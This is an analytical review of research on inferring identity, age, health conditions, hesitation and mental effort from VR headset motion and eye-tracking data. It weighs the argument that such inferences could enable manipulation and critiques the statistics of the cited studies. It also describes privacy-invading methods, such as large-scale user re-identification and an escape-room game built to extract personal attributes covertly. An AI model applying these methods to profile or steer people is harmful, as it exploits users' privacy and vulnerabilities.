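# Inferring mental states from behavioural telemetry, and the risk of manipulation by AI

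## What is recorded, what can be inferred, and why it might enable manipulation

Behavioural telemetry is data that a device or online service records automatically about how a person moves, looks, types, clicks or talks. Most of it serves an engineering purpose. For example, a virtual reality headset has to track the wearer's head to draw the right picture, and a shop's website has to register a click to open a page. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to infer from the same records who someone is, roughly how old they are, whether they are hesitating and what they may be feeling. Many critics worry most that a company or government will use this information to manipulate people, which roughly means steering them by bypassing their judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it.

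### The telemetry stream

A consumer virtual reality headset usually comes with two hand-held controllers. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023) reports that such a system measures the position and orientation of the head and both hands between 60 and 144 times a second. For each of these, position takes three numbers and orientation takes four in the paper's encoding, so each frame holds 21 numbers. Other counts give 18 because orientation can also be recorded as three angles. At 18 numbers and 90 frames a second, twenty minutes of use yields nearly two million measurements, a figure the trade news site UploadVR reported from an article by the Stanford researcher Jeremy Bailenson.

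Other sensors and services add streams of their own.

- **Gaze:** some headsets also track eye movements, pupil size and blinks, signals from which researchers have estimated the stress of goalkeepers in virtual reality, according to the survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023).
- **Touch:** Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Hand Motor Function*, studied whether the way people draw and drag on a tablet can help to detect cognitive decline.
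- **Typing:** the timing and position of finger taps on a virtual keyboard can let an eavesdropper reconstruct the keystrokes, passwords included, according to *mmSpyVR* (2024).
- **Clicks:** a game's model can learn what a player likes, fears, avoids and buys, as *AI Native Games* (2026) points out.
- **Chat:** conversational AI in phone apps, wearables and smart-home devices can collect emotional material continuously over long periods, a concern that workshop participants raised in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025).

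### Who can see it

*SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers on motion privacy in virtual and augmented reality. The central assumption of its threat model is that other parties receive motion data through ordinary use, without having to break into anything. What each party can do with the data depends on its position in the data flow.

The maker of the headset or its operating system receives the raw signal at full quality, before any protective software can alter it, and may decide whether such software runs at all. It is also the easiest party to hold to account, because everyone knows who it is. App developers receive live motion data through the platform's programming interfaces. Other users see the wearer's motion in an avatar, which they can film and convert back into joint positions. Their data is lower quality, but the wearer may never find out who kept it.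 Some people find recordings later, in research datasets, application logs or leaderboards. BeatLeader, a fan-run leaderboard for the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, publishes a motion recording with every score so that others can verify the score. Nair and colleagues took their data from BeatLeader, with the players' consent.

Restrictions on sensor access do not closely match how sensitive the data is. *When VR Meets BCI* (2026) reports that the official development guidelines let an app read a headset's accelerometers and gyroscopes in the background without limit, while most eye trackers have tighter restrictions. It also matters how widely an observer can track a person. *BehaVR* (2023) distinguishes an app that observes people only within its own sessions from a device maker that can follow the same person across apps.

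### Five things to infer from one session

In a hypothetical half-hour session in a VR headset, a seventy-year-old woman plays a round of *Beat Saber*, slicing blocks in time to music, then answers a quiz, watches a few 360-degree videos and orders lunch at a virtual snack bar. Researchers have studied all of these activities, but in separate experiments on different people.

A round of *Beat Saber* could reveal a player's identity, provided the system already holds an earlier recording of that player. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) describes a model that identified players of the game from head and hand motion alone.

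The round also gives some evidence of her attributes, meaning lasting facts such as age, height or political leaning. Nair and colleagues surveyed 1,006 players and trained a separate model for each of 50 attributes. Their age model correctly distinguished older from younger players 78.3% of the time when they averaged its output over 100 recordings per player, but only 64.9% of the time with a single recording, which is all that one round supplies.

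Head and hand movements during a quiz may reveal passing mental states. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Wen and Miller (2025) had 24 people answer two-choice questions while wearing a headset. Participants then marked, on a recording of their own session, when they had felt confused, hesitant (understanding the question but still weighing the options) or ready to answer. The study tested whether models could identify those moments from two-second windows of movement.

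Emotion is harder to infer from the headset alone. Li, Bailenson and colleagues (2017), in *A Public Database of Immersive VR Videos*, found that viewers who turned their heads from side to side more tended to rate a video as more pleasant, and that head pitch, the nodding movement, correlated with excitement. Finding these correlations is a long way from building a program that can label one viewer's feelings. Benavides, Carrión-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Virtual Reality Through Multimodal ECG and Postural Fusion*, built such a program for fear, anger and joy in a game, but it needed heart-monitor electrodes on the player and a camera in the room.

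The way a person uses an ordering kiosk could reveal a vulnerability, a condition that makes them easier to harm through influence. In *Digital Marker for Early Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues asked 51 older people to order a specified meal at a virtual kiosk and pay with a four-digit code. The 31 patients with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's disease, moved their hands more slowly than the healthy participants (0.17 against 0.23 metres a second) and took longer (105 against 40 seconds on average). Kim and colleagues did not test whether such patients are also easier to manipulate.

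One recording can serve several of these purposes. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that a developer can often keep the motion data and the learning algorithm and change only the labels, for example to train a model that guesses people's gender instead of their identity. They group the risks somewhat differently, combining attention with emotion and adding intentions and preferences. They found no study that tested all of their categories at once.

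### How to read the scores

Every score compares a prediction with a label, the ground truth, and labels differ in quality. Nair and colleagues used players' own survey answers, and Kim and colleagues used diagnoses by two neurologists. Two other experiments labelled people by the situation they were put in, and a model can match such labels without detecting the feeling they name. Benavides and colleagues counted anyone in the frustrating ball game as angry and anyone playing with the virtual dog as joyful, although the dog scene sometimes bored people who stayed in it for long. Brunyé, Okano and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Mental States via Linear and Non-Linear Body Movement Dynamics*, labelled ten service members as stressed in the session in which a belt gave them electric shocks. Their average anxiety score rose from 33.2 to 38.4, but in so small a group chance could explain the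 difference (p = 0.10).

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. Nair and colleagues tested each model on equal numbers from two groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their model for political orientation was right 58% of the time on 100 players, eight percentage points better than guessing. This result barely passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044), and among 50 attributes, two or three would be expected to pass by chance. When the task is to identify a person, the accuracy of guessing depends on the number of candidates. Ibragimov and colleagues note that 50% accuracy is worthless with two candidates but extraordinary with 55,000, where a guess is right about 0.0018% of the time.

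Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kim and colleagues tested their model on 15 people, nine of them impaired. It flagged all nine and one of the six healthy people, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 90% (nine of the ten people flagged were impaired). Its F1 score, which falls towards zero if either precision or recall does, was 94.7%.

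The model's precision would be lower in the general public, because it depends on the base rate, or how common the condition is among the people tested. In that test group, the base rate was 60%. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 people are impaired and the model makes errors at the same rates. It would flag all 100, plus a sixth of the 900 healthy people, which is another 150. Precision would drop to 40%, so most of the people flagged would be healthy. The error rate of one in six is itself uncertain, because it comes from a single healthy person being wrongly flagged.

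Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when the condition being predicted is rare. One of Wen and Miller's models, a random forest, scored 91.6% accuracy on readiness with an F1 of zero, meaning it never correctly identified readiness. Participants had marked readiness so rarely that a program could reach about the same accuracy by never predicting it. Wen and Miller attribute the high accuracy to a "clearer motion signature", but the F1 scores in that test are evidence against this explanation. No model scored above 0.156, and human observers scored 0.099.

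Accuracy also depends on whether the model was trained on data from the person being tested. Wen and Miller first trained their models on the opening 70% of each person's session and tested them on the rest. Their best model reached an overall F1 of 0.426, close to the human observers' 0.431. When they held out one person entirely and trained on everyone else, the same model's F1 fell to 0.307. The second test is the right guide to what an app can infer about a stranger. A platform with a long history of someone's movements might do better than that, but to match the higher figure it would also need labels marking when that person hesitated, which few headset users would provide.

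### The argument in five premises

The case for concern about manipulation runs as follows.

1. Parties with a motive to influence people hold the data.
2. AI can infer useful things from it.
3. Those inferences make influence stronger.
4. Some of that influence is harmful manipulation.
5. Existing limits do not prevent it.

Premises 1 to 3 are questions of fact. Premise 4 is largely a question of value, and premise 5 is a bit of both.

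Rosenberg (2026) warns in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that if advertising pays for augmented reality glasses, individually tailored influence could become a common way to sell things in the physical world. Nair and colleagues, a group that includes Rosenberg, point to headset makers that have lost up to $10 billion a year on hardware and have deep roots in advertising. They call this a temptation but do not show that any manufacturer has acted on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, claiming that manipulating behaviour is becoming a core business model of the internet in general. The evidence that companies have the motive and the data therefore looks solid, but the use of motion data for manipulation remains a forecast.

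How accurate an inference must be to be useful depends on who is using it. A guess about a patient that is right 58% of the time would be useless to a doctor, but an advertiser who reaches ten million people might profit from guesses that accurate, since the wrong ones cost little.

The claim that inference strengthens influence needs its own evidence, because a company could know that a customer is hesitating and still not know what to do about it. Rosenberg relies on an analogy with salespeople, who win trust and draw out objections in conversation, and on the short film *Privacy Lost* (2023), in which virtual waiters read a family's expressions and sell each member more. These examples illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it. A test would compare a persuader that has the inference with the same persuader without it. If the inference made no difference, this version of the argument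 would fail, but two worries would remain. The first is privacy, since a woman whose headset has marked her as impaired has lost some privacy even if nobody sells her anything. The second is that a system that tries a message, measures the reaction and adjusts could grow more persuasive without ever identifying a state of mind.

People who agree on all of those facts can still disagree about what counts as harmful manipulation. According to *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build long-term models of their users, the line between support and manipulation depends on transparency, the user's endorsement, whether the effect is reversible and whose interests it serves. An observer can check whether a user knew about an intervention or could undo it, but how much each criterion should count is a moral judgment. *AI Native Games* describes personalisation as often beneficial,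 but objects to opacity and to the imbalance between company and player. Even Rosenberg does not regard an AI that upsells customers as a threat to society, only one that uses the same tactics for propaganda.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts gambling and addictive substances, which governments regulate heavily, with online manipulation, which it describes as unregulated. That last claim is sweeping and needs checking country by country. Consent offers little protection because, as Nair and colleagues observe, users may agree to the collection in terms of service without knowing what their movements reveal. Technical defences can protect a wearer from the headset's maker only if they act before the sensors capture a movement, and only three of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed concern such methods.

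## Recognising people and their lasting attributes from movement and gaze

People can recognise their friends from the movement of a few points on the body. In a 1977 experiment that *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* summarises, Cutting and Kozlowski showed viewers six people they knew, each visible only as eight moving points. The viewers named the right person 38% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. A VR headset tracks only three points, the head and the two hands, but it measures them precisely, and a computer can compare these measurements with recordings of thousands of people.

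Identity has by far the most evidence behind it of anything researchers have tried to infer from headset motion. Ibragimov and colleagues found 62 papers on extracting private information from such data. Of these, 49 are about recognising people, while only eight are about demographic attributes such as age and eight about health or physiology.

### How a model picked out one *Beat Saber* player from 55,541

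*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* used nearly 2.7 million recordings from the BeatLeader leaderboard, made by 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. The 2023 study was about a hundred times larger than any before it.

They first grouped each player's recordings into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than ten minutes. Training and test recordings always came from different sessions, and nearly always from different days, so the model could not succeed by learning where someone stood in the room during a particular session.

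The program then turned movement into a fixed-length list of numbers. Each time a player sliced a block, it took the second before the cut and the second after it. For each second, it reduced each of the 21 streams of numbers from the headset and controllers to a minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, giving 105 numbers per second and 210 for each cut.

They added 22 context features to these, which describe the block (its position, type and colour, for example) and the cut (its angle, speed and accuracy). Context lets the model compare players who are doing the same thing. In a trial with 500 players, the model identified the right person from a single cut 14.8% of the time using only the context features, 80.1% using only one second of motion, and 93.2% using all 232 numbers.

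The remaining problem was the number of people. The researchers used LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its running time and memory use grow with the square of the number of people it must tell apart, so a single classifier for everyone would have needed over a week and almost four terabytes of memory. The researchers built three layers of smaller classifiers instead.

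1. The first layer divides the players into ten groups of about 5,500, with one classifier for each group. Every classifier names somebody from its own group, even if the player belongs to another, but the classifier for the correct group usually gives its answer the highest probability.
2. The second layer does the same after reshuffling the players into ten new groups. The program adds the logarithms of the probabilities from both layers, which favours a player on whom the two layers agree.
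3. The third layer has five classifiers, each trained on a set of players whom the first two layers tended to confuse with one another.

One layer alone was right 90.2% of the time, two layers 91.0% and all three 94.3%.

Each player contributed five minutes of training data. The system then identified the right player out of 55,541 in 94.33% of cases when given 100 seconds of new movement. Its accuracy was 73.20% with ten seconds of movement and 48.45% with two seconds, the time around a single cut.

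The researchers also measured how much each kind of feature helped the trees separate players. Static body measurements accounted for 22.9% of the total, motion for 73.9% and context for 3.2%. These shares do not show how accurate a model would have been without the motion features. The eight most useful features were all stand-ins for height or arm length, such as the highest point the headset reached. Together they supplied about 12 bits of information, enough to tell roughly 4,000 people apart (2¹² = 4,096). Singling out one person among 55,541 takes almost 16 bits, so body size alone was not enough.

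### How far the result carries

Every player in the test was also in the training data, and the system always had to name one of them. A company that wants to know whether a new account belongs to an old customer has a harder problem, because it must also recognise when the account belongs to someone new, which the 94% figure doesn't measure.

The players were also doing the same thing in training and testing, and many were very good at it. About 5,000 of them had posted at least 100 recordings, and the system identified these veterans more than 99.5% of the time. Players with five recordings or fewer were significantly harder to identify. The researchers attributed this to muscle memory, noting that veterans and novices supplied the same number of training samples. They may be right, but a veteran's samples could come from many more sessions, and later work has found that spreading training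 data over several sessions improves identification by itself.

The equipment is a further complication, because motion data carries traces of the hardware. In their survey of 1,006 players, Nair and colleagues could often infer from movement alone which of two classes of controller a player had (85.0% correct) or which of two classes of headset (76.7%). Someone who always plays on the same headset may therefore be recognised partly by the headset, and nobody knows how much the 94% would fall if everyone switched headsets.

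Recognition also works outside *Beat Saber*, at least in smaller groups. The earlier benchmark was *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020). Its 511 participants simply watched videos in a headset, because the researchers wanted to avoid any task designed to bring out differences between people. After training on less than five minutes of data per person, their system identified 95% of the participants. However, each person's recordings all came from the same day, and the *Beat Saber* researchers argue that height and similar measurements are enough to separate a few hundred people who are mostly looking around. More recently, *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of neural network on players of the adventure game *Half-Life: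 Alyx*. The change of activity is useful, but the dataset includes only 71 people.

### Recognition weakens over weeks

Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, measured how much week-to-week changes in the way people move affect whether they can be identified. They used recordings of 183 students who attended up to eight weekly classes in virtual reality, each about half an hour of discussion and building. The model received the speed and acceleration of the head and hands but not their positions, so it could not be used to measure anyone's height directly.

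When training and test data came from the same sessions, about five minutes of movement was enough to identify 71.7% of the students. When the model was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, five minutes identified only 49.2%, and two full sessions identified 77.6%. Guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time, so all of these results are strong, but testing people within a session makes recognition look easier than it is. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment that reached 99.62% on 34 people by pooling four lessons from a single day, and this effect may partly explain that result.

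The 2024 study isolated the effect of delay by training the model on one week's data and testing it on another's. It measured multiclass AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks the right person above another picked at random, so guessing would score 50%. The fitted estimate was 86.3% after one week and 74.4% after seven. The researchers then applied the same rate of decline to a model as accurate as the *Beat Saber* one, and calculated that its accuracy among ten candidates would take more than 40 weeks to drop to 90%. I would not treat that figure as a precise forecast for a product, and the researchers also urge caution, because it extends a rate of decline from classroom discussions far beyond eight weeks and applies it to a different activity.

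The loss also matters more to some observers than to others. Someone who finds an old recording in a leaked dataset has to identify the person despite all the time that has passed since it was made. A platform that records the same logged-in customer every week can keep retraining its model on fresh data. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* reports that this retraining makes recognition more stable.

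### Recognising people by their gaze

The strongest gaze results come from researchers at Meta, which makes the Quest headsets, and Texas State University. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) used gaze recordings from 9,202 people, made with a headset whose eye tracking is about as good as a consumer model's. The researchers studied two tasks. In verification, a person claims to own a device, and the system compares their gaze with one stored record. In identification, the system searches all the stored records for the closest match.

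Their neural network turns five seconds of eye movement into a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it on 6,747 people to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people, then tested it on the other 2,455. The *Beat Saber* classifier could name only players it had trained on, but this network can compare two recordings of people who were not in its training data. That makes it a better model of how a company might link strangers' accounts.

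With 20 seconds of gaze data, the best version wrongly rejected the true owner 2.4% of the time, at a setting where it wrongly accepted one impostor in 50,000. This meets the standard of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, which allows up to 3% false rejections at that setting.

Much of this success seems to come from anatomy. An eye has an optical axis, which runs through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil, and a visual axis, which runs from the most sensitive part of the retina to whatever the person is looking at. The angle between the two differs from person to person. When the network received only the visual axes of both eyes, it rejected the true owner 93.1% of the time. Adding the optical axes cut this to 17.7%, and training for longer and combining four networks reduced it further. An app that receives only where someone is looking would probably recognise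 people far less well than the headset's maker could.

In a follow-up on the same 9,202 people, Lohr, Proulx and colleagues (2025) removed the need to calibrate the tracker for each user. Their paper, *Ocular Authentication*, found that combining optical-axis gaze with images of the area around the eye, including the lashes and skin texture, performed better than either alone. Raw images may reveal even more. The review *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* warns that images from eye-tracking cameras can contain the iris pattern, an established biometric, and that an intruder would need only one such image to obtain it.

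These tests favoured the system in two ways. Participants followed a dot around a screen rather than looking around freely, as they would in a shop, although a jumping dot and a gliding dot gave similar results. The interval between enrolment and test was also short. Accuracy is expected to fall over longer intervals, according to the 2024 paper, though it cites earlier work in which gaze signatures stayed fairly stable for up to three years. Longer intervals could be tested with the GazeBase dataset, which followed 322 college-aged people for 37 months, according to *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025). However, its data came from a laboratory tracker that took 1,000 readings a second, compared with the headset's 72.

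### Why the number of candidates matters

When Lohr and colleagues increased the number of people in the test from 250 to 5,000, verification stayed about equally accurate but identification got worse. Verification always involves one comparison, however many people are enrolled. Identification compares the target's new recording with every candidate's, so each additional candidate is another chance for someone else's recording to match it more closely than the target's own earlier recording does.

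A system that accepts one impostor in 50,000 is good enough to unlock a headset. If an operator used the same setting to search for one person among ten million, about 200 strangers would also match.

The 2024 paper estimates that identification from gaze might fall to the level of guessing at around 148,000 candidates. This estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from tests on about 5,000 people, using a curve based on the square root of the number of candidates. A falling curve of that shape has to cross zero somewhere, even if identification from real gaze data would stay better than guessing.

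In their review, Ibragimov and colleagues found no other paper that measured performance as the candidate set grew. The 50 papers on defences tested from 4 to 56,082 people, with a median of 61, so their accuracy figures cannot be compared directly. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend reporting results at several sizes, such as 50, 100 and 150 people. They also point to a public collection of recordings from about 105,000 users. The collection suggests that a large candidate set would be easy to assemble, but it is not evidence that a model can tell all those people apart.

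An operator may only need to tell a few people apart. For example, a system might have to choose among four people to work out which family member is wearing a shared headset. Identifying an anonymous stranger among all headset owners is much harder, and would probably require other clues, such as location, to narrow the list first.

### What the survey of 1,006 players found

Recognising someone can reveal their attributes without further inference. If a company links a player to an old account that lists her date of birth, it does not need to estimate her age from how she swings her arms. Inferring attributes from movement matters most when no such record exists.

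The main evidence is the *Beat Saber* survey by Nair and colleagues. The table gives four of their 50 results, based on up to 100 recordings per player. The intervals are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Attribute | Test users | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 60 | 86.7% | 78% to 95% |
| Age | 60 | 78.3% | 68% to 89% |
| Any mental disability | 100 | 63% | 54% to 72% |
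| Political orientation | 100 | 58% | 48% to 68% |

The interval for an accuracy p measured on n people is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For political orientation, the standard error is 0.049, which gives a margin of just under ten percentage points either way. The interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The paper's p-value of 0.044 also looks too low, because it is the chance of guessing at least 59 of 100 correctly. The chance of guessing at least 58 is 0.067, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

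The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest. The researchers reached their totals by drawing small test groups at random three to seven times, so the same player could appear more than once. They made three draws for the attributes with the strongest results and mostly four or more for those with weaker results. If they ever drew again because a result was weak, the p-values would be too low.

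Chance would be expected to produce two or three false hits among 50 attributes, but Nair and colleagues report 41 hits. Of these, 33 passed a stricter 1% threshold, at which chance would produce an average of about 0.5. Movement clearly reveals a good deal about players. Chance is a serious explanation only for the weakest results, including the one for politics.

The 86.7% accuracy for height measures how well the model told tall people from short ones, which is easier than classifying people of all heights. For attributes measured on a scale, the researchers usually excluded people in the middle, and only 191 players remained in the height data.

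The result for mental disability is more likely to be real than the one for politics, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about an individual. With a single recording, accuracy was 52.6%. Even at 63% accuracy, if one player in five had such a condition and the model's error rate was the same for players with and without it, about 70% of the players it flagged would not have the condition.

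### Inference by proxy

A model can predict an attribute without detecting any direct sign of it. Nair and colleagues think this is likely for marital status, which their model classified correctly 73.3% of the time, and employment status (71.7%). Age affects movement, and older people are more likely to have married, so a model could infer marital status from movement even if marriage itself, as seems likely, doesn't change how people slice blocks.

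A made-up example shows how far a proxy can go. Imagine equal numbers of older and younger players, where 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger group have married. A model that detects age with 78.3% accuracy, and assumes that older players have married and younger ones have not, would be right about marriage 67% of the time:

0.783 × 0.8 + 0.217 × 0.2 = 0.67

Hardware could work in the same way. Nair and colleagues' model distinguished people with higher incomes from those with lower incomes with 68.8% accuracy, and part of that accuracy might come from detecting expensive headsets.

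Proxy inferences fail in predictable cases. The model in the example would misclassify most young married people, and it would do worse in a country where people marry later. Over 80% of the *Beat Saber* players surveyed were male, so they are also an unusual group. An advertiser, though, may not care how a guess is made as long as it is correct often enough. Proxies also make privacy harder to protect, because removing one attribute from the data achieves little if others that correlate with it remain.

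Systems built only to recognise people can also reveal their attributes. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, examined 11 models that turn gaze, voice, typing or walking into an identity code for logging in. They trained simple classifiers to predict gender from the codes alone. Accuracy was highest for voice, at up to 94.8%. For gaze, it ranged from 56.9% to 77.8%, and the highest gaze result came from the network design that Lohr and colleagues used. Accuracy reached 69.1% for typing and 70.4% for walking.

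Khan and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but not all their datasets had equal numbers of men and women. The dataset that produced the 56.9% figure had 55 men among 96 people, so always answering "male" would be right 57% of the time. The typing dataset that produced the 69.1% figure was about 60% male. Unless the test groups were balanced, the weakest gaze result shows no leak and the typing result shows a modest one. This objection does not undermine the voice result or the best gaze result. The paper's results for age from typing, between 52% and 66%, are harder to interpret because they should be compared with the share of people in the most common age group.

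### Personality and health from gaze

The claims about gaze go well beyond gender. *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* says eye-tracking data could reveal things such as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia, personality, drug use and sexual preferences. It gives no accuracy figures for any of them, so they are best read as possibilities that researchers have raised.

The research on headsets is thin by comparison. The papers that Ibragimov and colleagues collected include one on diagnosing dyslexia from eye movements and one on classifying personality during conversations with virtual humans, the latter a preliminary exploration according to its title. Finding that a group of patients moves its eyes differently on average is very different from picking out the patients among a headset's ordinary users. The second task faces the base-rate problem again, and a model may also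 rely on proxies. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, for example, the model may simply be detecting age. Until someone tests these inferences on new people in everyday use, gaze is much better established for recognising people than for learning about their character or health.

### Games built to draw out personal data

A game designed to collect personal information could reveal more about its players than *Beat Saber*, which was not built for that purpose. In *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2023), Vivek Nair, Gonzalo Garrido and colleagues built an escape room game with puzzles designed to reveal personal information without the players noticing. According to the later survey paper by Nair and colleagues, the game revealed more than 25 attributes within a few minutes, including height, wingspan, age and gender.

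Such a design lets the developer control what the player does. In the *Beat Saber* survey, the model separated long from short wingspans with only 68.8% accuracy, perhaps because few songs require players to stretch out both arms. A puzzle that requires players to press two distant buttons at once would measure wingspan almost directly. A developer could hide a test of eyesight, memory or reaction time in much the same way.

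The escape room also used microphones and cameras, so its results do not show how much came from the puzzles and how much from the extra sensors. It still shows why the *Beat Saber* figures are not an upper limit. *Beat Saber* was not designed to find out about its players, but an operator who controls the virtual world can keep setting new tasks until a player's attributes are clear.

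## Reading attention, hesitation and confusion from movement and gaze

Psychologists use the term cognitive state for a passing condition of mind that concerns how someone is handling a task. Confusion, for example, can come and go within seconds. Someone who is confused does not understand what the task requires, while someone who hesitates understands it but has not yet chosen what to do. Attention is what a person is concentrating on, and cognitive load is how much mental effort the task takes.

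Attention, hesitation and confusion are tied to a task, unlike emotions such as anger, so researchers can check for them by changing the task. They can make a question ambiguous, or ask people to remember more letters, and see whether the answers become slower or less accurate. This check is imperfect because a sum that strains one person may bore another, so many studies also ask people how they felt.

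### Hesitation and confusion during a quiz

Wen and Miller's quiz experiment is the most direct test with ordinary headset data. The 24 participants, students aged 20 to 28, each answered 30 questions, some of them deliberately confusing. The participants then reviewed their sessions and marked when they were reading, confused, hesitant or ready. "Ready" meant that they had settled on an answer and were waiting for a cue to give it.

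Participants seem to have understood "confusion", "hesitation" and "readiness" in much the same way. Each wrote an account of their thinking on two questions, and others judged which states it described. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for confusion, 0.62 for hesitation and 0.95 for readiness. Even with shared definitions, people may misremember exactly when they stopped hesitating.

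For each two-second window, the researchers reduced head and hand movement to 105 summary numbers, the same set that the *Beat Saber* identification study used. They trained several models, and a neural network called ResNet did best overall. The table gives its F1 scores. The second and last columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall on familiar people, meaning those whose earlier movements were in the training data.

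| State | Share of windows | Human observers | ResNet, familiar people | ResNet, new people | Always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 46% | 0.839 | 0.651 | 0.515 | 0.63 |
| Hesitation | 47% | 0.543 | 0.659 | 0.383 | 0.64 |
| Confusion | 19% | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.32 |
| Readiness | 8% | 0.099 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.431 | 0.426 | 0.307 | 0.43 |

In their abstract, Wen and Miller describe the models as "achieving comparable performance with human observers". This claim rests on near-equal averages for the observers and for the model on familiar people, but the two tasks were different. The observers watched clips of another participant, with the question hidden, and had no labelled examples of that person to learn from. The model had such examples. The like-for-like comparison is between the observers' average and the model's lower score on new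 people.

Some of the human lead comes from reading, which was easy to guess because every clip began as a question appeared. Without reading, the observers still lead, averaging 0.295 compared with 0.238 for the model on new people.

Matching the observers is also a low bar. A program that answered "yes" to every state in every window would never miss a real case, so its recall would be 100%. Its precision would equal the base rate p, which gives

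F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Averaged over the four states, this comes to about 0.43, as good as the observers or the neural network. The observers rated only some of the clips, so the base rates in their sample may have differed slightly.

Movement carries some information about hesitation. When ResNet flagged hesitation in a familiar person, it was right 63% of the time, while hesitation was present in only 47% of the windows. For confusion, the figures were 20.5% and 19%, barely better than chance. On new people, the best model for hesitation was right in 59.7% of windows. Human observers were right in 65.8%, and always answering "no" would have been right in about 53%.

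Brunyé and colleagues also tested their models on people left out of training, and these models too had trouble detecting uncertainty. Ten service members aimed a controller at faces and indicated whether each was happy or angry. Making the faces harder to see increased uncertainty, cutting accuracy from 84% to 71%, but the models could not reliably tell from movement which version a person was doing. They also failed to detect workload reliably, although the time pressure meant to raise workload had little effect on accuracy. The models did better at detecting the sessions with electric shocks, with an AUC of 0.76 (guessing would score 0.5). With ten people, this is only a promising pilot result.

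### What the eyes reveal about mental effort

The pupil widens when someone thinks hard, but it responds much more strongly to light. Yilmaz, Karadeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Cognitive Load From Visual Reflexes*, measured both effects in 22 headset sessions. Changing the whole view from dark to bright grey shrank the pupil by 1.52 millimetres on average. They then kept the display's brightness constant while people either listened to spoken digits or added each digit to the one before. Pupils were 0.38 millimetres wider when people were adding than when they were only listening, a quarter of the effect of light.

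In an ordinary game, the brightness changes whenever the player looks around. Yilmaz and colleagues found that the pupil reacted about five times as fast to light as to effort, which might help to separate the two. However, they smoothed the effort signal much more heavily, which makes changes look slower. Arousal is harder to rule out, because the same brain system widens the pupil when a person concentrates and when they are excited. Average pupil width during the easy task also varied between people, from 2.9 to 7.3 millimetres, so a single measurement means little without knowing what is normal for that person.

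These confounds are less of a problem for operators who control the virtual scene, because they can hold the brightness steady, as the researchers did, or at least record how bright each image was.

Eye movements also provide clues. Researchers divide them into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. A long fixation is good evidence of what has someone's attention, although people can stare at a page while thinking about something else. Evidence of effort is less direct and depends on the task. In *GazeMind* (2026), a study of smart glasses by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, people's eyes jumped less as reading problems got harder but more as a card game got harder. A model trained only on the reading data would therefore tend to mistake harder rounds of the card game for easier ones.

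Lu, Guan and colleagues (2026) warn in *EveLoad* that a model can also score well by learning where a task makes people look. To prevent this, they had 20 people follow targets across the same 190 screen positions at all six levels of difficulty. Their model identified the level with about 96% accuracy. But the two easiest levels showed green dots while the rest showed letters, and at half the levels the targets changed twice as fast. A model could use these differences to identify the level without measuring effort. Lu and colleagues also trained and tested on the same people and split the data at random, so moments from the same run could end up in both the training and test sets.

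*GazeMind* is a better guide to performance on new people. Its 152 participants solved reading problems, played the card game and did a listening task, rating their mental effort aloud every 15 to 30 seconds. The system gives a language model, GPT-4o, four things:

- a table of the last five seconds of gaze data
- rules for interpreting gaze in the current task
- a profile of the user
- three labelled examples from similar people doing the same task

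The system correctly classified effort as low, moderate or high 62.7% of the time when tested on 46 people held out of its database. Conventional models trained on the same data scored between 33% and 38%, close to guessing if the three levels were equally common. A smaller language model, which might run on the glasses, scored 50.6%.

People facing the same difficulty agreed on a rating only about 61% of the time, so the researchers suggest that the subjectivity of the ratings limits accuracy to around 60%. But this disagreement doesn't establish a limit, because two people can find the same problem differently hard and both report it correctly. A good enough gaze model could then predict both ratings.

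Few studies of gaze and effort test on new people. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) describes one that did, which distinguished two levels of effort with a moderate 69.6% accuracy but needed a skin conductance sensor as well as gaze data.

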